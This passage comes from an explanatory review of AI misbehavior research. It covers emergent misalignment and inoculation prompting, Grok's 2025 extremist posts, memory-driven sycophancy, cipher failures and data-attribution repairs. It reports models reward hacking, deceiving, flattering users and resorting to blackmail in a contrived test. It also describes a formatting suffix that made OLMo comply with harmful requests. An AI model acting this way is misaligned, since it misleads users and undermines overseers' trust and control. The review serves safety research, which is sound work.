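| 10,000 benign examples afterwards (GPT-4o) | 20% | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Inoculation, misaligned answers (GPT-4.1) | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| Inoculation, model says it is Hitler (GPT-4.1) | 31% | 1% or less in most runs | Nearly 100% |

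Diluting the insecure code with other data appeared to eliminate malicious answers to the standard questions, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, but asking for Python formatting brought them back. Later training on benign examples worked much better, leaving only rare misaligned answers. With inoculation, the model was more likely to claim to be Hitler when the cue was present than it was with no repair.

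The educational data from the original study had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 percent. This control data still shows that apparent intent matters, but having the user request insecure code in the training examples did not always prevent misalignment.

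The cues that trigger the behavior can also be hard to guess. Some inoculated models claimed to be Hitler after the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate of such claims ranged from zero to 90 percent among models that differed only in their random seed.

Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Claude's training differs from Dubiński's experiments in ways that probably help. Claude trains on its own attempts, while most of Dubiński's models imitated answers from elsewhere. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from its own inoculated answers, the inoculation prompt later produced misalignment 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6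 percent when another model had written the answers. Claude also reasons before it answers. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent, but replacing the reasoning with empty tags still lowered it to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning may explain only part of the improvement.

MacDiarmid's team also saw conditional misalignment in a realistic setting. After ordinary safety training on chats, their reward-hacking models behaved well in chats, but up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

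### Which account predicted anything new?

The explanation based on apparent intent has the best record of leading to fixes. It came from a single control experiment with insecure code, and the same idea then reduced the misalignment that followed reward hacking, a different behavior in a different kind of training. However, it did not predict that a harmless sentence about a class could bring the misalignment back.

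A rough version of the distance account did better there, since Dubiński and colleagues used it to find the cues that exposed misalignment after all three repairs. Li and colleagues developed a way to measure distance only later, so their work explains these results only after the fact. Their measure also failed to predict which paraphrases of a question, or which random tokens added to its end, would make the answers worse. A direction they fitted to the harmfulness of earlier answers predicted this moderately well, but it requires a model that is already misaligned.

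Persona features predicted that more bad data would make a model misaligned, even when standard tests still showed no misalignment. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model that had learned to reward hack. That model showed no misalignment on OpenAI's main test but was more deceptive on others.

None of these accounts can yet predict how misaligned a new model will be, partly because misalignment is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment for the same answers changed substantially with the judge or the threshold. It describes the cause of the broad generalization as an open question, partly because researchers have tested their explanations on such different models and data that the results can't be used to choose between them.

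## Failures that begin in deployment

Dubiński and colleagues had to search for the cues that made their repaired models misbehave. A company can supply such a cue by accident through the text and software it puts around a model. This seems to have happened in July 2025 to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers people who type "@grok" in a post on the social network X.

### Sixteen hours of extremist posts

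On July 8, 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It also produced many stereotypes about Jews and named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Neo-Nazi accounts were goading it, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

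xAI published its explanation that Friday night, and the web page *groks instructies* reproduces the full statement. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the model had started adding an old set of instructions to what Grok received. The language model itself had not changed. Staff noticed the posts the next morning, and xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the update.

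The old set had eleven instructions, including harmless ones such as replying in the language of the post. To find which ones caused the behavior, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three. In these, xAI had told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

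xAI deleted the whole set and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had set Grok off. It also added monitoring and new checks before release.

An earlier incident had a simpler explanation. On May 14, 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said an unauthorized change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and, SpaceDaily reported, promised to publish its prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

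In Woodward's terms, the May instruction was the more specific cause, because it determined what Grok talked about. None of the eleven items added in July mentioned Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from the threads, from searches or from what the model had learned in training.

### What xAI's account leaves unexplained

xAI's statement gives no figures for its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. The design of such a test also matters. If any one of the three lines had been enough to cause the posts, deleting them one at a time would have changed nothing and made all three look innocent.

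The timing is also a problem for xAI's explanation. The Daily Dot mentions strange replies going back to July 5, two days before the update that xAI blames. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's truth-seeking Grok AI peddles conspiracy theories* describes claims Grok made about Jewish executives in Hollywood after an earlier update, which Musk announced on July 4. Over that weekend, xAI also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. NPR linked the posts to this line, which xAI removed on the same Tuesday that it switched Grok off. The old instructions may explain why Grok became so much worse on July 8, but they can't explain replies from before xAI added them.

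Other observers doubted that any prompt could have done this. Before xAI gave its account, Solomon Messing of New York University said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but did not test this. Thezvi also wrote that, by all reports, people who used Grok privately saw nothing similar. If the private and public versions ran on the same model, a change in training can't be the whole explanation.

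### Triggers and dispositions

xAI and its critics could both be right, because they were making different comparisons. A trigger is a condition in deployment that sets off a behavior. A disposition is a model's tendency, fixed in its weights, to respond to that condition in that way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three lines raise the rate of extremist replies in hostile threads from 0.1 to 10 percent in one model, and from 0.1 to 0.2 percent in another. Someone who compares the first model's replies on Monday and Tuesday will correctly blame the lines, while someone who compares the two models on Tuesday, when both received the same lines, will correctly blame the first model. The 10 percent rate depends on both the lines and the first model's disposition.

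xAI's ablations compared prompts for a single system. To learn about the disposition, someone would have to put the same lines and threads to other models. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although the lines are public and it would cost little. xAI's description of the instructions as "deprecated" offers a hint, because it suggests that Grok had once run on them. If it did so without praising Hitler, then something else about the system must have changed in the meantime.

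The closest available comparison is *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which used the same scripted users with several assistants. After a scripted user revealed an identity on abortion, only Grok mirrored that identity in later answers about guns. The scripts were identical, so the difference must come from the systems, either the models or hidden instructions around them. Grok also changed between releases. Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, still accommodated conservative users on abortion but had stopped accommodating liberal ones. The audit acknowledges that its results don't show why the behavior changed.

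The origin of Grok's disposition is also unknown. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cites internal documents that told xAI's data annotators to mark examples of "woke ideology". Such labels could shape a model's politics, but nobody has shown that they contributed to the July posts. Researchers still find ways to get antisemitic answers from other companies' chatbots too, according to The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism*.

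### Sycophancy that grows with use

Grok's instructions changed overnight, but a trigger can also build up over weeks as a chatbot accumulates conversations and notes about its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, and with a short memory profile that a language model had summarized from those conversations.

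An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o made these judgments and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Real conversations | Memory profile |
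|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Every model received the same contexts, which allows a comparison that is missing for Grok. GPT 5.1 evidently lacked the disposition that the profiles triggered in Gemini, although GPT 5.1 was far from candid even without the profiles.

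Jain and colleagues suspect that the profiles' large effect came more from the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer than from what the profiles said about the students. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. When the researchers substituted unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The figures for Llama are less reliable because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

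Content did matter when the models explained political issues. The students rated how closely explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views on a four-point scale. The conversations alone made no significant difference, but students rated the match a quarter to half a point closer when the model had inferred their views very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

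### How stored notes lose the correction

Commercial memory systems extract short notes from a conversation and insert them into later ones. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three of them with simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. The model then got a question that the misconception would lead it to answer wrongly. The researchers took the questions that a model had answered correctly without context and counted how often it switched to the answer the misconception favored. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

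| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated question) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The full conversation contained everything the notes did, yet it did much less harm. One reason is that the notes tend to record what the user believed and omit the assistant's objections. Mem0's average rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral misconception (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). With Zep, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8 to 15.7 percent, so its notes probably preserve some of the assistant's objections. When the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 percent.

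Bensal and colleagues also varied the notes and the surrounding prompt separately and, unlike xAI, published the numbers. On moral dilemmas, the usual notes in the usual memory prompt produced a rate of 31.2 percent. Replacing the notes with the full conversation in the same prompt lowered the rate to 21.4 percent, and presenting the notes as chat history lowered it to 20.0 percent. The team considers the extraction of notes the main cause, but on these questions the way the prompt presents the notes seems to matter about as much.

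*PersistBench* (2026) asks only objective questions, never for an answer from the user's point of view, and still finds models that mirror false beliefs stored in memory. This design avoids the possible objection that a model that knows a user's moral views should take them into account.

### When changing the surroundings is enough

Three changes to Mem0 reduced sycophancy on moral dilemmas without retraining. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of whether the system remembers long conversations.

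| Change | Sycophancy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's turns too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Store a summary instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries were about as short as the notes, so the improvement doesn't come from storing more text. With summaries, sycophancy was still about twice the 6.1 percent measured with the full conversation in the same series of tests. Bensal and colleagues consider neither of the two stronger repairs ready for use. Including the assistant's turns often led Mem0 to record the correction as another of the user's beliefs, and the summaries have no way to resolve contradictions as they pile up.

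Switching memory off would remove this trigger, but it would also remove notes that sometimes correct the model's mistakes. When the user had been right about a moral dilemma and the model initially wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the right answer 87 percent of the time. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether agents can tell when to use a memory and when to ignore, limit or update it.

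A repair in deployment is enough when the developer controls every route by which the trigger can reach the model and the failure stays rare on new inputs. A company that runs both the chatbot and its memory can meet the first condition. xAI could not easily meet it with Grok, which reads strangers' posts and searches the web. xAI's simulations of the original threads were a sensible check on the July repair, but they covered inputs already known to cause trouble.

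The name "MechaHitler" soon resurfaced with Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the posts. When users asked for its surname, the model sometimes gave an objectionable answer. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, searched the internet for one and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Output from the earlier deployment had thus become input to Grok 4. xAI again changed the prompt, this time telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

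Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. It had no official instruction to follow them, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what its company or Musk had said. The prompt had no faulty line to delete, so xAI added one to counteract the habit, as OpenAI did with its instruction against goblins. The weights stayed the same, so a business that uses the model with its own prompt may still get the old behavior.

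An expert quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* called such prompt changes and filters "Band-Aids" and thought a real fix would probably require retraining. This undervalues them for an emergency on one platform, since deleting a few lines takes minutes, much less time than retraining. But each deletion is tested against a particular model, and the next release may respond differently to the same prompt. Outsiders can detect such a change only if they have saved the earlier model's answers. The political audit could compare two releases of Grok because its author had saved Grok 3's answers in February 2026. By the time the study appeared, nobody could query that model anymore.

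## Predicting failures before they appear

OpenAI explained the goblins after employees and users had noticed them, and xAI explained Grok's posts after switching Grok off. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues instead started from the pretraining objective, next-word prediction, and asked which tasks should be hard for a system trained that way. Biologists can reason this way too. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year, and scrub jays rely much less on buried food, so one would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and they do.

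### Why an improbable answer should be harder

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so it shouldn't matter whether that sentence is common or strange. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the input is proportional to

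P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A trained network estimates the fit imperfectly, so several answers remain possible and the more likely text has an advantage.

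Suppose a message decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it." To use invented numbers, the network's estimate of the fit is 0.9 for "code" and 0.02 for "come", but "come" is 100 times as likely in that position. Multiplying fit by likelihood gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so the network writes "come" about 69 percent of the time.

The argument is about the task the network is trained to do, and it holds even if the network does not carry out this calculation. The argument led to three predictions. Models should do worse when the right answer is improbable text, and worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. Improbable inputs should also cause errors, but less often than improbable answers.

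### The cipher experiment

To test the first prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words in that set to make a third, even less probable one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences from rot-13 and 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

The journal version of *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) tested five models and included all 25 possible cipher shifts. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and fewer than 3 percent with any other shift. It put 80 percent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Sorting numbers served as a control because both directions are common, and there GPT-4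 scored 82 and 80 percent. As predicted, improbable inputs had little effect on accuracy in most tasks.

In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues predicted which mistakes the models would make. They changed one word in each news sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, so one message contained the phrase "a bridge of their owl". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence, in this case with "own", more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence than a low score, because many theories predict that a model will sometimes fail at ciphers, but few predict what it will write instead.

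The results support the prediction better than they support the claim about origin behind it. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that other training objectives might produce the same effects, because any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sentence is. They did not test this by training a model on a different objective. They also claim only that some tasks are harder than others, so a model that scores near 100 percent on both kinds of task does not count against the claim. That limit is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute as models improve.

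### After the training changed

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was also trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A follow-up by the same group, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that o1's accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1 also used far more tokens on a rare acronym task, which uses the second letter of each word, than on the common version, which uses the first, though its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9 percent and 100 percent).

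These scores are now out of date. In 2024, the group had already noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run programs did much better on such tasks, since a few lines of code can decode any shift. More recent studies look for a related effect, in which a model solves a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes o3 and Qwen3-32B applying the standard solutions for well-known puzzles to subtly altered versions. When a prompt included a statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, the model treated the statement as a typo.

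In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which follows from counting the days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 percent on the originals and 50.7 percent on the altered versions. People averaged 50.5 percent on the originals and 80.5 percent on the altered versions. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong.

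All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, so familiar text still influenced their answers in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. The models answered without extended reasoning, and the gap could be much smaller in models that reason first or in those released since.

### Forecasts from inside a model

A forecast can also start from a model's activations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were wrong. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, requires a theory of how the model solves the task. To judge whether an item's price lies between two limits, for example, the model should work out how the price compares with each limit. The method then has three steps:

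1. Find the part of the activations that carries this intermediate result, by swapping it between prompts and checking that the answer changes as the theory predicts.
2. For a new prompt, copy the same part of the activations into several earlier prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the copied result implies. If it rarely does, predict that its answer to the new prompt is wrong.

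The table compares this method with two others. Output confidence is the probability the model gave to the first tokens of its answer, and measuring it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The probe uses activations from the end of the prompt, regardless of their role in the computation. The scores are AUC values, the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. In each cell, the first score is for familiar prompts and the second is for prompts with an irrelevant change that none of the methods had trained on.

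| Task (and change) | Output confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two limits? (currency format) | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Which person does the sentence refer to? (language of the names) | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Exam questions (distracting text) | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Following an instruction (rewording) | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

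The probe did very well on two of the familiar tasks but lost most of its advantage when the prompts changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings that Huang and colleagues tested. Its lead in those settings was small on exam questions and on following an instruction, two tasks whose mechanisms researchers only partly know. On longer instruction prompts, another version of output confidence beat it, scoring 0.93 against 0.86. Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer, so it can predict how a grader will judge that answer but not what the model will write.

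Other studies show why probes should be compared with predictions based on outward behavior. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.81 in both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier that saw only features of the written reasoning, such as its length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was real but smaller than the margin the study had set. A probe may also succeed just by recognizing difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) guards against this by testing probes on tasks they were not trained on and checking whether they can distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task.

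A mismatch between a model's activations and its output may be a more useful signal. In *Legible Failures* (2026), models had to recall which obligation in a prompt belonged to which entity. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often read the right obligation from its activations. A mismatch between the probe's result and the model's answer identified errors with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.95 across eight models.

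### Classes of failure and single outputs

A forecast based on a failure's origin applies to a class of inputs and usually to many models, but it can reveal little about a single answer. In the cipher results, predicting that GPT-4 will fail is right 87 percent of the time for shuffled sentences but only about half the time for ordinary ones. A forecast based on a mechanism can rank individual answers, but only for a model that someone has already examined.

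Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give a clear example of this difference. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested properly, or did neither. A model could therefore learn to count or to check nesting, and the two rules would give different answers only on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but doesn't nest properly. The data and objective were the same for every model, so they can't explain why some models learned one rule and some the other. Depth, other training settings and the random seed all affected which rule a model was likely to learn. But models with attention heads that tracked nesting errors on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, and knowing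 whether a model had such heads helped predict its behavior even when its settings were known.

Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. When the researchers made attention uniform, which stopped these heads from tracking errors, the models followed the rule more closely. A feature can predict a behavior well without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were the most reliable under changed conditions, so causal evidence still seems valuable where researchers can get it. Developers also can't fix a behavior by repairing a feature that doesn't cause it.

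The two kinds of forecast fail for different reasons. A forecast from an origin may fail when developers add a new training stage or new tools, as happened with the gap between common and rare tasks in o1. A forecast from a mechanism may fail on new inputs even if the weights stay the same. In the parentheses models, about a quarter of the heads of one type attended to different tokens on unfamiliar strings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chats but that did not carry over when the same model read web text. The next model may also compute the behavior differently, or use the same heads with less effect, as with sycophancy in Llama-3.3.

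Evidence about mechanisms also accumulates faster than evidence about origins. One model can supply thousands of outputs for testing a mechanism, while a claim about how a training objective affects models in general gains about one observation per model. Even these observations are not independent, because models from different companies share so much of their training.

### Hindsight

Once a failure is known, it is easy to find something in a model's training that would explain it. A broad explanation may even fit opposite results. Before testing o1, McCoy and colleagues thought that training for reasoning might make the model less sensitive to probability, or that the sensitivity might remain because o1 had probably also been trained on next-word prediction. They found some of each and called the results consistent with their approach. They were open about this reasoning, but when a theory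 allows either outcome, the one that occurs is only weak evidence for it.

Testing on new data helps, and Shapira's reward gap, SimHack, and Brown and Young's simulation all predicted results they had not been fitted to. But researchers can still try several analyses and report only the one that worked, or change what counts as success. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) warns that this is especially easy with language models, because most criteria for judging them are written in ordinary prose that anyone can reword. To prevent this, the study fixed its predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring scripts in one file before collecting any data.

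A fair test of an explanation would do the same, and also state how large an effect to expect and which result would refute the explanation. Before a training run, someone who attributes sycophancy to biased raters could measure the reward gap and list the prompts on which agreement should increase. Someone who attributes it to the opinion heads could predict in advance which questions a particular model will get wrong once a user suggests an answer. Each prediction should have to be more accurate than a simple forecast, such as assuming that the model will behave like its predecessor.

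A third party should hold the record of a prediction. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) predicted a threshold of 0.435, give or take 0.03, before its main experiment, but acknowledges that its timestamped files are local records and not a third-party registry. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol publicly on March 25, 2026, after a pilot on 14 models, and then ran it on six models released later. The main test was on Grok 4.20, the first of the six. Nobody could have tuned the analysis to Grok 4.20's answers, because the model did not exist when the protocol was registered.

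Registered predictions about AI misbehavior are still uncommon. Chang and colleagues, who studied jailbreaks in identically trained models, registered each prediction before the relevant run, along with the rule for interpreting the result. They also listed checks that came out differently than expected. Their finding that shared data barely determines which jailbreaks work is therefore harder to dismiss as hindsight than most results on the subject.

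Registration doesn't guarantee that predictions will succeed or that researchers will follow their plans. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, nine of 13 outcomes matched what it had specified in advance. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, has a ledger with separate columns for predictions that passed, failed or could not be scored, and its first pilot prediction failed. Fascendini and colleagues registered a plan to accept one answer per riddle, but later found that some riddles had other valid solutions and accepted those too. Because the original plan was on record, they reported both sets of scores, and the gap between original and altered riddles appeared in each.

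## Repairing the cause and repairing the symptom

In 1957 the biochemist Vernon Ingram traced sickle cell disease to a change in a single amino acid of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Knowing the origin did not give doctors a treatment. American regulators approved the first drug for the disease, hydroxyurea, only in 1998, and it works mainly by making patients produce more fetal hemoglobin. A gene-editing therapy approved in 2023 also raises fetal hemoglobin. In its main trial, nearly all patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The therapy leaves the sickle mutation in place, so patients can still pass it on to their children.

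AI developers face a similar choice. They can often suppress a fault without changing its origin, and they may know the origin without having a practical way to change it.

### For and against going back to the origin

The best argument for repairing the origin is that the fault otherwise returns in the next model. OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins, for example, would not have stopped a later model trained with the same reward and examples from picking up the habit. Repairing the training also helps businesses that use the model with their own prompts.

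Retraining is expensive, but a more serious objection is that the same training often produces both the fault and something people want. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) examines one such case. A good assistant should keep a correct answer when a user merely insists, but change a wrong one when the user offers good evidence. In roughly half of the settings where a repair improved one of these abilities, the other got worse. This happened with DPO, supervised fine-tuning and steering. The two abilities also shared 38 to 90 percent of their 50 most important neurons, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03 percent expected by chance. The objection therefore applies to repairing the mechanism as well as to retraining.

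### From activations to training examples

To repair training data, developers must first find the examples that caused the misbehavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, finds them by starting from a change in the model's activations.

The fault was in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo family. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", it complied 95 percent of the time. Before DPO it had refused both versions, so the preference data were the natural suspect. The search had four steps:

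1. Collect 150 harmful requests with added writing instructions that the model refused before DPO and answered after it. Run both responses through the pre-DPO model, average the activations over each response, and subtract the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of the 150 differences is a behavior vector, b.
2. For each pair in the preference data, subtract the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's. This gives a vector d for the pair.
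3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of b and d. A high value means that the pair favors the chosen response in much the same way as the fault favors compliance.
4. Remove the highest-ranked pairs, or swap their labels, and repeat DPO.

To check b, the researchers added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied with more harmful requests, but only when they came with a writing instruction.

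In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful or crude request and the rejected one declined. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63 percent on 120 prompts from real users. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly lowered the model's math score. Both repairs made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language-model judge. Those two methods did better only when the researchers removed very few pairs.

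Twenty language models had written the responses. Dropping every pair that involved any of four suspect models cut harmful answers by 84 percent, but probably also removed far more data. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would have removed about 37 percent of the pairs. The four suspects varied with the ranking method, and the 84 percent comes from the most effective set.

*Concept Influence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a method that uses so little compute can work. It shows that simple probe-based methods approximate a form of influence function, a more compute-intensive calculation that estimates how much each training example contributes to a behavior.

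The method still requires someone to notice the fault first. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a follow-up that looks for surprises in the preference data. This can reveal behavior that few researchers would think to test for. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, the approach revealed that preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

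### Why a diffuse origin escapes

Ranking examples helps only if some of them contribute much more to the fault than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 of 378,000 pairs account for 60 percent of the training influence toward a behavior. Removing them would eliminate most of that influence. If every pair contributed equally, removing 30,000 would eliminate only about 8 percent, however good the ranking. The influence behind OLMo 3's sycophancy seems to be spread across many pairs, and the same method failed there even after Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 of them.

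Deleting training examples can fail to fix a fault even when a small set of examples is enough to cause it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* studies two traits of Gemini models, which often doubt that the year is 2026 and sometimes resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. The model acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but largely did not when the same prompts came with OLMo's original responses, so the responses were the main cause.

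In 734 of the prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to just these prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the responses to 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did almost nothing. Google DeepMind suggests that when the clearest examples are missing, the model still learns the behavior from milder examples or from the general character implied by the rest of the data, while replacements give it something else to learn.

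Deleting training examples differs from replacing their responses in much the same way that ablating part of a network differs from patching in activations from another run. An investigator who only deletes examples may wrongly conclude that they didn't matter. A developer may need better responses to the same prompts instead of a filter. These results are preliminary, and a third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much less on who wrote the responses.

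### A repair without a diagnosis

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026) studies a repair that doesn't target any particular cause. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for good behavior in general and measured how far the improvement spread.

A language model wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, such as health and law. Each conversation came with its own grading criteria. In one, a user writing about turmeric asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier exists, and a good answer withdraws the claim. These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data. A baseline model was trained on standard data alone with the same computing power.

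The model trained on the traits beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Another model, whose extra data covered only health, still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. Its score on one test of cheating at impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better. Jagadeesh and colleagues write on OpenAI's alignment blog that this kind of transfer initially surprised them.

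A control experiment shows that the trait rewards caused the gains. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations with the trait rewards, but on none of them when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

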